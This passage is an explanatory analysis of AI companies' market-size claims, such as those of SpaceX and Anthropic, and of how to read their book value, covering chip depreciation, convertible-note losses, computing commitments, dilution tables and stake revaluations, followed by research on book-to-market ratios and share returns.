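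An AI market estimate should therefore state the price it assumes and the year it applies to.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes the biggest market claim in a 2026 prospectus but gives no year for it. The filing describes "the largest actionable total addressable market" in history and divides it into seven lines. AI makes up 93% of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), but SpaceX's AI business supplied only $3.2 billion of its 2025 revenue, about 17%, and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The connectivity business, mainly Starlink satellite internet, brought in 61% of revenue but accounts for less than 6% of the claimed market.

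In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, Cape Fear Advisors tried to reproduce each line of the estimate from the sources SpaceX lists. Some of its reconstructions come very close. For home broadband, 1.75 billion households outside China and Russia paying $42 a month would spend $882 billion a year, against SpaceX's $870 billion. The household count is solid, but the price is doubtful because it applies to every household, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Starlink's average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 as it expanded into cheaper markets. Cape Fear Advisors puts the research firm Omdia's forecast for all fixed broadband worldwide at $440 billion to $470 billion in 2030, about half of SpaceX's figure.

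The mobile line seems to assume that 6.5 billion phones would each bring in $9.50 a month. Starlink Mobile fills gaps in ordinary phone coverage, but the estimate includes billions of people who rarely leave that coverage.

For AI infrastructure, the reconstruction multiplies the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by the 2025 rental price of an older Nvidia chip, $3.33 an hour. The result is $2.95 trillion, while SpaceX's estimate is $2.4 trillion, so SpaceX must have used somewhat different inputs. The rental price was about $8 an hour in early 2023. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, which Cape Fear Advisors thinks is plausible, SpaceX's estimate would shrink to about $1.3 trillion.

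SpaceX's own sales are evidence against that forecast. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. The deal also covers storage and networking and probably includes newer chips, so the prices aren't directly comparable. But the deal shows that buyers were willing to pay well over $3.33 per chip per hour for good capacity in 2026.

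Enterprise applications account for $22.7 trillion, or 80% of the total. Cape Fear Advisors traces this figure to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, that put the entire global digital economy at the same amount. That would include online shopping, streaming, telecoms and digital banking. SpaceX lists the report among its sources, and the match is hard to explain as a coincidence. But SpaceX says it excluded China and Russia, which a worldwide figure would include. Either the exclusion doesn't apply to 80% of the total, or the figure came from somewhere else.

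If the tracing is right, SpaceX also counted some markets twice, since the digital economy already includes broadband and advertising. AI markets overlap too. An insurer pays Anthropic for Claude, and Anthropic uses part of the money to rent chips from SpaceX. Adding applications to infrastructure counts that part of the insurer's money twice, and a company that won every customer in both markets would be supplying many of the chips to itself.

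The next table replaces SpaceX's figures with narrower ones, in billions of dollars a year. The replacements come from forecasts and measurements that Cape Fear Advisors collected, except those for infrastructure and business software. Where Cape Fear gives a range, the table uses the top figure.

| Line | SpaceX | Narrower figure | What the narrower figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 370 | 370 | Current market |
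| Home broadband | 870 | 470 | All fixed broadband, 2030 |
| Mobile | 740 | 30 | All satellite-to-phone service, 2030 |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 | 1,260 | SpaceX's figure at $1.75 per chip-hour |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | 760 | 75 | Whole market, 2030 |
| Digital advertising | 600 | 600 | Current market |
| Enterprise applications | 22,700 | 1,500 | Current business software spending outside China |
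| Total | 28,440 | 4,305 | |

The narrower total of $4.3 trillion is about 15% of SpaceX's $28.5 trillion. It is too strict as a TAM because it uses forecasts of what customers will spend, which are lower than the most they could spend. SpaceX also sensibly left out markets that don't exist yet, such as asteroid mining. But $4.3 trillion is already about 230 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Market size never limited the company's growth, so the higher estimate gives an investor very little new information, and the share SpaceX can win matters far more.

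### The $30 trillion reported for Anthropic

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. According to Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, the company reached the figure by looking at all the work AI models could complete. The estimate is more than twelve times the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 index the year before, which was $2.4 trillion.

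The Journal's $30 trillion figure came from unnamed people describing a planned pitch, two months before Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, so it should be cited as a press report and not as a figure from the prospectus.

Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because the US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year, but the company sells worldwide, and world output is about $120 trillion. Wages are a better yardstick. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of the world's income, which would be more than $60 trillion. The reported market is therefore nearly half of what all the world's workers earn, including farmers, nurses and builders. AI models that work only on computers could not do that much of today's work, so reaching that figure would require capable robots, a lot of new work, or both.

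The claim is less absurd after the reductions from the wage example. If $30 trillion is the value of work AI can do, half of employers adopt it, and sellers capture 20% of the value, the market is $3 trillion. If $30 trillion is the total pay for jobs that AI can only partly do, the 30% factor also applies, and the market is $900 billion. Either figure is many times Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, and well above the nearly $200 billion of yearly sales that Nolan says the company hopes to reach by the end of the decade. An investor can reject the $30 trillion figure and still think Anthropic has plenty of room to grow.

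The accounts contain better evidence of that room to grow. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. The Fortune 500 spend roughly $18 trillion a year in total. If they spent 1% of that on AI, the market among those companies alone would be $180 billion a year.

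Whether a market estimate counts software budgets or wages now matters in practice to Anthropic's investors. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Fried, puts spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. Anthropic's run rate is already about 5% of that. Its reported goal of nearly $200 billion in revenue for the end of the decade would be about 13%, a huge share for one supplier. Anyone who expects growth well beyond that has to believe that customers will pay for AI with money they now spend on staff. The best evidence would come from the customers, who know whether their AI spending has replaced hiring or come on top of it.

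### Uber and the argument over a growing market

Uber's history shows that both narrow and broad market estimates can be badly wrong. In June 2014 investors valued the company at $17 billion, not counting the new money they were putting in. In *Uber Isn't Worth $17 Billion*, Damodaran valued it at about $5.9 billion. He assumed that taxis and car services were a $100 billion market growing 6% a year, that Uber would win 10% of it, and that it would keep 20% of each fare.

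Bill Gurley, whose firm Benchmark had invested in Uber, replied a month later in *How to Miss By a Mile*. He argued that Damodaran had measured the market as it was before Uber. Uber's cars came faster, passengers didn't need cash, and the service worked in suburbs where taxis were scarce, so people would take rides they would never have taken by taxi, and some would give up owning a car. Gurley put the potential market at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion. He had a financial interest in a high number, but his argument could be tested. The following January, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that passengers in San Francisco were spending about $500 million a year on Uber, in a city where the taxi market had been about $140 million.

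Damodaran accepted part of this. In 2015 he used a broader market and raised his valuation to about $23 billion, though by then investors valued the company at $51 billion.

Damodaran's assumptions imply about $18 billion of fares for Uber in 2024, ten years after the exchange. Passengers spent about $83 billion on its rides that year, more than four times as much. That is about 18% of Gurley's lower market estimate, a plausible share for a market leader. Gurley was right that a better product can enlarge its market, and Damodaran's market estimate was too small.

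Uber's own estimate fared worst. Its 2019 prospectus put the market for personal travel at $5.7 trillion by pricing nearly every mile that people travel by car or public transport. The $83 billion of rides in 2024 was about 1.5% of that. Food delivery and freight brought Uber's total estimate to $12.3 trillion. Uber also gave a serviceable market of $2.5 trillion for the 57 countries where it operated, but that still included trips people were making in cars they already owned.

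Gurley's case worked because he explained which new customers would come and why, and he could point to results in one city. An AI company that claims to enlarge its market should be able to do the same.

### The big market delusion

Companies in a market can be bad investments even if the market grows as large as everyone hopes. *The Big Market Delusion* (Bradford Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) explains how companies become overpriced when many enter a promising market at once. Each company's founders and investors believe it will be among the winners and price it accordingly. Because the companies compete, they can't all win, and their combined prices exceed what the market can support.

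Suppose eight startups sell claims-reading tools in the $1 billion market estimated earlier. Investors value each one as if it will win 40% of the market, or $400 million of revenue, and pay five times that revenue, or $2 billion. The eight together cost $16 billion. But the whole market at five times revenue is worth only $5 billion, so the investors as a group will lose more than two thirds of their money even if the market estimate is right. This can happen without any investor being foolish, because each one looks at a single company and nobody adds up the market shares.

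Internet stocks are the classic case. Nolan notes that in October 1999 the 199 that Morgan Stanley analyst Mary Meeker followed were worth $450 billion, with combined sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion. Cornell, Rob Arnott and Lillian Wu applied the idea to electric carmakers in early 2021, when investors had pushed up nearly all of their shares together. Electric car sales grew enormously, but Lordstown, Fisker, Nikola and Canoo had all filed for bankruptcy by early 2025.

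Online advertising, another of Damodaran's examples, is less clear-cut. In 2015 he calculated that the share prices of the companies he examined implied about $520 billion of online advertising revenue in 2025, which looked like more than the market could provide. The market reached about $600 billion, according to SpaceX's prospectus, and Google and Meta took about $420 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. So investors had not overestimated the market. Those who bought Google and Meta did well, but many of the smaller companies fell far short of the revenue their prices had implied.

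The main weakness of this idea as a warning is that the companies' combined revenue needs can be compared only with a forecast of the market, and the forecast can be too low, as recent forecasts of AI revenue were. Damodaran estimates that AI companies together need about $5 trillion of yearly revenue within ten years. Whether that looks reckless or reasonable will depend on how much work AI ends up doing.

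An investor can still add up the market shares that different valuations require. SpaceX's claimed market and Anthropic's reported one overlap heavily because both include most of what businesses might pay AI to do. That is fine, since two companies can compete for the same customers. But it would be a mistake to pay prices for SpaceX and Anthropic that each require a large share of that market without checking whether those shares, plus those of OpenAI, Google and the rest, total more than 100%. Brunicki makes two compatible predictions, that the winners in AI will be larger than any companies before them and that many of the startups now valued in the billions will "go to zero".

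### Whether market claims predict returns

There is very little evidence on whether companies that claim huge markets go on to do badly. No widely cited study seems to compare the market sizes claimed in a large set of prospectuses with later share returns, so the argument relies mostly on famous cases.

These cases are mixed. WeWork, which rents out shared offices, claimed a $3 trillion market in 2019, according to Dina, and abandoned its planned share sale. It listed two years later by merging with a public company, and went bankrupt in 2023. Uber survived and became profitable, but its shares rose only about a third between its 2019 offering and the end of 2024, while the S&P 500 index roughly doubled. SpaceX's shares had weakened by late August 2026, but two months of trading is too short a period to judge by. People also remember these claims because they were extraordinary, and nobody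 tracks the modest ones that came before poor returns.

The closest research is on growth forecasts. *IPO Pricing* (Cogliati, Paleari and Vismara, 2011) covers 184 companies that went public in France, Germany and Italy, and compares the cash flow growth implied by each offer price with the growth that followed. Actual growth was much lower, and the median company was overvalued by 74%. This supports the suspicion that sellers of new shares are too optimistic about growth, but it doesn't show that a large TAM is a sign of that optimism.

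A proper study would have to separate the effect of a company's market size claim from the effect of the company's size. A company with little revenue will almost always have a huge market relative to its sales, and Ritter's figures show that companies with low sales do poorly after listing. Researchers would need to compare companies with similar sales that listed in the same year, and allow for differences in how they define their markets.

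### What market size is good for

A market estimate is most useful for ruling out ideas that are too small. Suppose a $200 million venture capital fund expects most of its investments to fail, so each one must be able to repay the whole fund. It looks at the firm that sells scheduling software to dentists, which has a TAM of $600 million. If the firm did very well and won 20% of the market, it would have revenue of $120 million. At ten times revenue it would be worth $1.2 billion, and a fund that still owned 15% would get $180 million, which is $20 million short of repaying the fund.

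The calculation shows only that the software doesn't suit this investor. Its founders could still become rich without venture capital, and a smaller fund could do well from the software. The calculation works because it is easy to count dental practices and check the price on an invoice.

Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly 900 venture capitalists in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* About two thirds said the market was an important factor in choosing investments, but only 8% called it the most important, far fewer than chose the team.

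A market size estimate can lead an investor to reject too many companies. Damodaran's 2014 valuation would have led an investor to turn down Uber, because he counted the customers of an existing product. The dental calculation doesn't carry the same risk, since better scheduling software won't create many new dentists. Before rejecting a company for its market size, an investor should ask whether a better or cheaper product would attract people who buy nothing today. If so, the bottom-up count is a minimum. It is an upper limit only when the number of customers is fixed and the price is unlikely to rise.

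## How to read book value on an AI company's balance sheet

A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes on a given date, and book value is the difference between the two. A market estimate, by contrast, describes sales that the company might make in the future.

An AI company's assets usually start with cash and short-term investments, such as government bonds it can sell within days. Unpaid customer bills, chips, servers, buildings and sometimes shares in other companies come next. Its debts include bills it hasn't paid, loans, leases on equipment it already uses, and money from customers for services it hasn't delivered. When an insurer pays $120,000 up front for AI credits, its supplier's cash and debts both rise by $120,000, so the supplier's book value doesn't change until the insurer uses the credits.

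A hypothetical AI lab has no sales and no debts. It raises $10 billion by selling 100 million new shares at $100 each. Its founders and staff hold another 900 million shares, so its post-money valuation is $100 billion. The lab buys $5 billion of chips at the start of the year and spends $4 billion on research and training over the year, which leaves $1 billion in cash. It spreads the cost of the chips over the years it expects to use them, an expense called depreciation. The table shows its accounts after a year, in billions of dollars, under three sets of assumptions.

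| | Chips last six years | Chips last three years | Chips last six years, training recorded as an asset lasting two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chips | 4.17 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| Trained model | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Book value | 5.17 | 4.33 | 7.17 |
| Loss for the year | 4.83 | 5.67 | 2.83 |
| Price-to-book ratio | 19.4 | 23.1 | 14.0 |

In each case, book value is the $10 billion that investors paid minus the year's loss. The lab has the same chips and the same model in all three columns. Its managers can choose between the first two because they estimate how long the chips will last, but US accounting rules don't allow the third.

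Book value also doesn't show how much a company has borrowed. If the lab had borrowed the $5 billion for its chips, it would have $6 billion in cash, $4.17 billion of chips and a $5 billion loan. Ignoring interest, its book value would still be $5.17 billion, but the lab would have to repay the lender before shareholders got anything.

### Why the trained model is missing

Since the 1970s, US rules have made companies count nearly all research and development as an immediate cost, with exceptions for some software costs. The reasoning is that nobody can reliably predict which research will pay off, and managers who could record it as an asset would be tempted to record the failures too. International rules are looser, and require companies to record development work as an asset once it meets certain tests, such as being likely to earn money.

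An AI lab's balance sheet leaves out its researchers' skill because the lab doesn't own its researchers and they can resign. It also leaves out most of the data the lab collected itself, although it may include a data license the lab bought if the license will be useful for several years.

A company that bought the lab for $100 billion would record the model and any customer contracts on its balance sheet at their estimated values, and the rest of the price as goodwill. The model could then add billions to the buyer's book value, even though it adds nothing to the lab's own.

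Treating a trained model as worthless is wrong when customers are paying to use it. But the table's last column is generous, because it assumes a two-year life and counts all $4 billion as useful, including the cost of failed experiments. Azhar found that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If the lab's model lasted only a year, it would have no value left by the balance sheet date, and book value would be $5.17 billion, the same as under the US rules. Those rules give a more accurate book value for AI models than for a drug that sells for a decade.

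The accounting method matters most while research spending is growing. If the lab spent $4 billion on research every year, it would report a cost of $4 billion a year under either method from the second year on. If it tripled its spending to $12 billion in the second year, it would report a cost of $12 billion that year under US rules, but only $8 billion if it spread each year's spending over two years. A fast-growing AI company therefore reports larger losses and a smaller book value than it would if it spread out the cost of research as it does the cost of chips.

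Even so, recording research and development as an asset would explain very little of the price investors pay. Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, or roughly $9.8 billion. Recording all of it as an asset would have increased book value by about 1% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May. Investors are paying for what the models might earn, which accounts that record assets at cost leave out under either rule.

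### The dispute over how long chips last

A company that expects its chips to last longer reports higher profits and a higher book value. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Yearly depreciation is $10,000 if the owner expects to use the chip for four years and $5,000 if the owner expects eight, although the chip and its price are the same.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, estimated in November 2025 that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He reasoned that Nvidia replaces its chips with better ones every two or three years, so companies shouldn't assume useful lives of five or six. Nvidia answered that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they actually use them that long.

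Companies disagree about how long their servers will remain useful. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half.

The argument over how fast AI chips lose value continued through 2026. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) treats the rents customers still pay for older chips as evidence against Burry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on November 18 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal, who teaches accounting at Columbia Business School, accepts that old chips still work but argues that this doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the chips earn enough to justify their cost.

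A chip can lose most of its value in two years even if it runs for six. Suppose the rent it earns after running costs falls by 30% each year, and its owner scraps it after the sixth. The table compares the share of its total rent still to come with the share of its cost still on the balance sheet.

| End of year | In the accounts, six-year life | In the accounts, three-year life | Rent still to come |
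|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% | 66% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| 4 | 33% | 0% | 14% |

For the first two years, the three-year schedule is much closer to what the chip is worth, which supports Burry. After that, it understates the chip's value, because the chip keeps earning money after its recorded value reaches zero. Charging more of the cost in the early years would track the rent better than spreading it evenly over either period, and Rajgopal notes that companies can choose the pattern of charges as well as the length.

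Actual rents have been less regular than in this example. The hourly rent of one older Nvidia chip fell by 58% between early 2023 and 2025. A company depreciating the chip over six years would have written off only about a third to two fifths of its cost in that time. But the 2023 rent reflected a severe shortage, and the high price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for computing in 2026 suggests that good capacity was scarce again. Rents during a shortage are weak evidence of how long chips will be useful once supply catches up.

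Under US rules, a company has to write equipment down only if the total cash it expects from the equipment, not discounted for time, is less than the recorded value. Book value can therefore be too high without requiring a write-down. The company usually tests a whole group of assets together, so profitable new chips can prevent a write-down of unprofitable old ones. Rajgopal adds that the test depends on managers' forecasts, which tend to be optimistic and which outsiders can't see.

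An outsider can calculate the average life a company assumes for its servers by dividing their average cost over a year by that year's depreciation on them. The notes to the accounts normally state the official range. If a rival uses a shorter life for similar chips, recalculating the company's depreciation with that life puts the two on the same basis. Cutting the assumed life from six years to three lowers the invented lab's book value by $0.84 billion, or 16%. The change is much bigger for a cloud company that owns most of what it uses. According to S&P Global (2026), Amazon spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that went on chips, a three-year life instead of six would add about $4.5 billion a year in depreciation from that quarter's purchases alone.

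### How Anthropic lost $104 billion and kept its cash

The dispute over chip lives hardly affects Anthropic's own balance sheet, because it mostly rents its computing capacity. Its losses have other causes. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion and a net loss of about $104 billion.

Anthropic's operating result, the profit or loss from running the business, was a loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo, the third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

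Most of the other $103 billion or so came from revaluing financing instruments, mainly notes that could convert into shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion through such notes, each convertible into a fixed number of shares, and its share price then triples. The notes are now worth about $30 billion, so the company adds $20 billion to its debts and reports a $20 billion loss, though it has paid out no cash. When the holders convert, the $30 billion debt becomes shareholders' equity. Book value ends up $10 billion higher than before the borrowing, which is the amount of cash the company received.

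A balance sheet dated before the conversion can therefore make a company look nearly insolvent when it has plenty of cash. The "pro forma" accounts in the prospectus are the ones to use, because they show the position as if the notes had already converted. Mowshowitz likewise calls Anthropic's notes "already de facto converted". The charge still matters because the earlier shareholders gave up shares worth $30 billion for $10 billion of cash, and they own a smaller part of the company as a result.

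An operating loss is easy to confuse with a loss that includes financing items. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, puts Anthropic's adjusted operating loss for the first half at over $8 billion, while the filing gives $693 million. The larger figure matches the $80.7 billion net loss minus the $72.4 billion charge for the notes, so it probably still contains other financing items. Using it as the cost of running the business would overstate that cost about twelvefold.

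OpenAI's accounts show a similar gap. On revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from running the business but $60.4 billion overall. But OpenAI's operating loss exceeded its revenue, so it was using up its investors' money much faster than Anthropic, whose operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic reported $131.85 billion in cash and short-term investments. Damodaran gives a cash balance of $114 billion, perhaps because he left out the short-term investments. Cash is easier to check and harder to inflate than other assets, so the quality of book value at a company like Anthropic depends mostly on how much of that money it has already promised to spend.

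### Commitments outside the balance sheet

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes the spending as spread over about two decades. Google's cloud service accounts for $121.3 billion of the total, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier.

Very little of what an AI company has committed to spend on future computing counts as debt. A company that has agreed to buy computing next year doesn't owe the money until it gets the computing, and a lease normally goes on the balance sheet only when the company can start using what it leased. Damodaran points out that Anthropic's statements show little investment in computing, either as capital spending or as debt, but that the company openly discloses its future commitments. They are in the notes and in the discussion of cash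 needs.

Putting the commitments on the balance sheet wouldn't change book value at first, since Anthropic would record both the right to use the computing and the duty to pay for it. But that right could later become worth less than the remaining payments. Suppose the invented lab agrees to rent computing for $2 billion a year for five years, and after two years the market price halves. The lab still owes $6 billion for computing it could now rent for $3 billion. The $3 billion loss is more than half its $5.17 billion book value, and the lab would report most of it only as the bills arrived.

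If Anthropic's prices are fixed and market prices fall 10%, it would overpay by about $90 billion in total, or roughly two thirds of its cash. So far, prices have moved in its favor. According to the filing, the short-term computing it bought in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. The long contracts are therefore valuable at 2026 prices, but book value leaves out both this benefit and the risk that prices fall.

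Payments of $69.8 billion are due in the twelve months from the end of September, equal to a little over half of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. The company expects to pay most of that from revenue, and its share sale brought in much more cash. But Damodaran notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and he sees the commitments as a source of default risk.

### The dilution table

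The dilution table in a prospectus compares the offer price with the net tangible book value per share. Item 506 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, requires this table.

Suppose the invented lab goes public after its first year, with chips that last six years. It has 1 billion shares and sells 100 million new ones at $120, raising $12 billion.

| Invented lab | Per share |
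|---|---|
| Price paid by new buyers | $120.00 |
| Net tangible book value before the offering | $5.17 |
| Increase from the new buyers' money | $10.44 |
| Net tangible book value after the offering | $15.61 |
| Dilution for new buyers | $104.39 |

The $104.39 is the part of the price not backed by recorded assets. A prospectus often also compares what old and new shareholders paid. Here, the new buyers supply 55% of all the money raised and get 9% of the shares.

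Selling shares at a high price makes the price-to-book ratio fall even if the business hasn't changed. At $120 a share, the lab's ratio is 23.2 just before the offering and 7.7 just after it. So it can be misleading to compare a company that has just listed with one that is about to list. It's better to calculate both companies' ratios before counting the new money.

A buyer of Anthropic's shares needed the final prospectus to calculate book value after the offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, was based on a sale of 801 million new shares, which would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of the price range. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold 1.1 billion shares at $83 and received $91.6 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million shares for about $2 billion, which added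 nothing to book value because none of the money went to the company. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting shares at the same price.

These figures give a rough estimate of the dilution, using cash alone. Adding the $117.6 billion of new money to the earlier $131.85 billion gives about $249 billion. The $1.3 trillion valuation reported at the first day's close implies about 13.4 billion shares, so cash was about $18.60 per share and dilution from the $83 offering price was about $64. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which implies the fully diluted count of about 18 billion shares. On that count, cash was about $13.80 per share and dilution about $69. The estimate leaves out Anthropic's other assets, its debts, and anything it spent between the accounts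 and the offering, so the official table will differ.

Either way, roughly four fifths of the price was for future profits. The share would be similar for almost any successful software company, so it isn't a sign of a bad deal. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on listing, comments in its template that investors care about how much of the company they get for their money, not about this theoretical dilution. The table matters more if the models stop selling, because shareholders would then have little more than the recorded assets, and only after the company had settled its debts and computing contracts.

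### How one company's price becomes another's book value

Most of the assets described so far are recorded at what the company paid for them, but the recorded value of shares in a private AI company can jump when another investor buys in at a higher price. If a cloud company pays $1 billion for 1% of an AI lab valued at $100 billion, and new investors later value the lab at $300 billion, the cloud company raises the recorded value of its stake to $3 billion, ignoring any dilution from the new shares. It reports a $2 billion gain before tax, which raises its own book value.

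The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* explains that accounting rules require Amazon to update the value of its Anthropic stake whenever a significant funding round sets a new price, though Amazon receives no cash from the update. The resulting gain was $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The May funding round then added about $50.5 billion to the recorded value of Amazon's Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter.

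Amazon (2026) reported that net income for that quarter more than tripled from a year before, from $18.2 billion to $62.6 billion. The total included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from Anthropic. Operating income, which leaves out such gains, rose 43%, from $19.2 billion to $27.5 billion. Analysts at S&P Global called operating income the cleaner measure. Book value rose by less than the headline gain because Amazon also recorded $15.9 billion of tax in the first half, mostly on the higher value of its Anthropic stake.

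The circularity goes further because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gets its $5 billion back, records $5 billion of revenue, and owns the shares. Anthropic has spent the money on training, so its book value returns to its level before the investment. If Anthropic's next funding round values those shares at $15 billion, Amazon's book value rises by another $10 billion before tax, even though Anthropic still has no recorded asset from the deal.

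Cape Fear Advisors observes that when the investor holds notes instead of shares, the investor's gain is a charge for the issuer, so a rising price can produce a large profit at one company and a large loss at the other. Adding the two sets of accounts together would cancel both. With preferred stock, the issuer usually records no matching loss, so the combined book value of the two companies goes up.

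In Amazon's defense, other investors led the May round that set the price. Six months later, the public offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion before counting the money it raised. By that standard, the $50.5 billion increase was cautious. If Amazon had left the stake at its original cost, its shareholders would have had a much worse idea of what they owned.

This method is weak because a small sale sets the value of a very large holding. The investors in the May round bought about 6.7% of Anthropic, and nobody tested what price Amazon would get for its whole stake. Now that the shares trade on the Nasdaq, companies that own them will generally have to revalue them every quarter. The chip and cloud companies that paid $83 a share had a paper gain of about $4.4 billion by the end of the first day, and a 17% fall in a later quarter would cause a similar loss.

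Anyone using price-to-book to value a company that owns part of an AI lab should take the stake out first. Suppose a cloud company has a book value of $500 billion, including $100 billion of shares in an AI lab recorded at market value, and similar companies sell for six times book value. Multiplying the whole book value by six gives $3 trillion, but this counts the AI shares at $600 billion, six times their market value. Multiplying only the other $400 billion by six and adding the shares at $100 billion gives $2.5 trillion.

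## How well book value has predicted share returns

A price-to-book ratio leaves out what a company's products might earn, but it could still help predict returns if investors tend to pay too much for companies with high ratios. Economists have tested this on listed companies since about 1980.

Each June, researchers use updated accounts to rank companies by book-to-market ratio, which is book value divided by market value, the inverse of the price-to-book ratio. A company with a book value of $2 billion and a market value of $10 billion has a book-to-market ratio of 0.2 and a price-to-book ratio of 5. The researchers group the cheap companies, which have high book-to-market ratios, separately from the expensive ones, and record each group's return over the next twelve months. Investors call the cheap group "value" shares and the expensive group "growth" shares.

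If the cheap group gains 12% and the expensive group 8%, the difference is 4 percentage points. An investor could earn that difference, before trading and borrowing costs, by buying the cheap shares and selling the expensive ones short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. The investor would earn the same 4 points if the market fell and the cheap group lost 6% and the expensive group 10%.

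### The original studies

The best-known version of the test is *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns* (1992), by the finance professors Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. They followed about 2,300 non-financial US companies from July 1963 to December 1990. They waited at least six months after the end of a company's financial year before using its accounts, so that the test relied only on figures investors could have read at the time. The table gives three of their twelve groups. Its ratios and market values are converted from averages of logarithms, so they describe a typical company in each group.

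| Group | Price-to-book ratio | Market value | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive 5% | 9.2 | $93 million | 0.30% |
| Fifth tenth | 1.4 | $80 million | 1.17% |
| Cheapest 5% | 0.36 | $14 million | 1.83% |

Shares with the lowest prices relative to book value returned 1.53 percentage points a month more than those with the highest, and returns rose almost steadily across the groups in between. The effect was about as strong in 1963–1976 as in 1977–1990.

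Much of the gap came from very small companies, because the calculation gave a $14 million company the same weight as the largest ones. In the smallest size group, the cheapest tenth of companies beat the most expensive tenth by 1.22 points a month, compared with only 0.25 points in the largest size group. The figure for the largest group is the relevant one for a company like Anthropic.

A year later, in *Common risk factors in the returns on stocks and bonds*, Fama and French (1993) built the measure that most researchers still use. They compared the cheapest 30% of companies with the most expensive 30%, separately for small and big companies, and gave more weight to larger companies within each group. From July 1963 to December 1991, the cheap shares returned 0.40 percentage points a month more than the expensive ones, or about 5 points a year. The average gap was 2.9 times its standard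 error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In a later study with James Davis, they found an average gap of 0.50 points a month between 1929 and 1963, a period they had not used when they designed the test.

Despite its advantage of 5 points a year, the cheap group would have trailed the expensive one in about three years out of ten, because the monthly results varied so much. This estimate assumes that each month was independent of the last.

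### Risk or mispricing

Economists still disagree about why shares that were cheap relative to book value earned higher returns. One explanation is that they are riskier. Companies with such shares usually have poor prospects, and Fama and French found that their earnings were low for at least five years before and after they were ranked as cheap. If these companies suffer most when the economy does badly, investors will hold their shares only at a price low enough to give a higher expected return.

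The other explanation is that investors make mistakes. They may become too gloomy about struggling companies and too excited about successful ones, and prices later correct. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny took this view in a 1994 study, which also found that expensive, fast-growing companies did badly. Fama and French tested one simple form of it, that shares that had done badly over three years would go on to recover, and found no effect. That counts against a general rebound of past losers, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes.

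Whether the pattern is a reward for risk or a pricing mistake affects how far an investor can rely on it. A reward for risk should last as long as people dislike the risk, while a mistake may disappear once enough investors trade against it. Fama and French wrote that their results were less likely to persist if prices were irrational.

### The weak spell after 2007

An investor who had held shares that were cheap relative to book value since July 1963 would have had 9.5 times as much money at the end of 2006 as one who had held expensive shares. By June 2020 the ratio had fallen to 4.3, a relative loss of 55%. This period of losses had lasted thirteen and a half years, while the longest earlier one had lasted less than four. The largest earlier loss was about 41%, at the height of the internet bubble.

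These figures come from Arnott, Harvey, Kalesnik and Linnainmaa, who examined the popular explanations. They found that cheap shares had become cheaper relative to the rest. This counts against the explanation that the strategy no longer paid because so many investors had copied it, since heavy buying should have made those shares more expensive. They also found no meaningful link between interest rates and the strategy's returns from 1926 to 2020, although another popular explanation was low rates, which should help companies whose profits lie far in the future.

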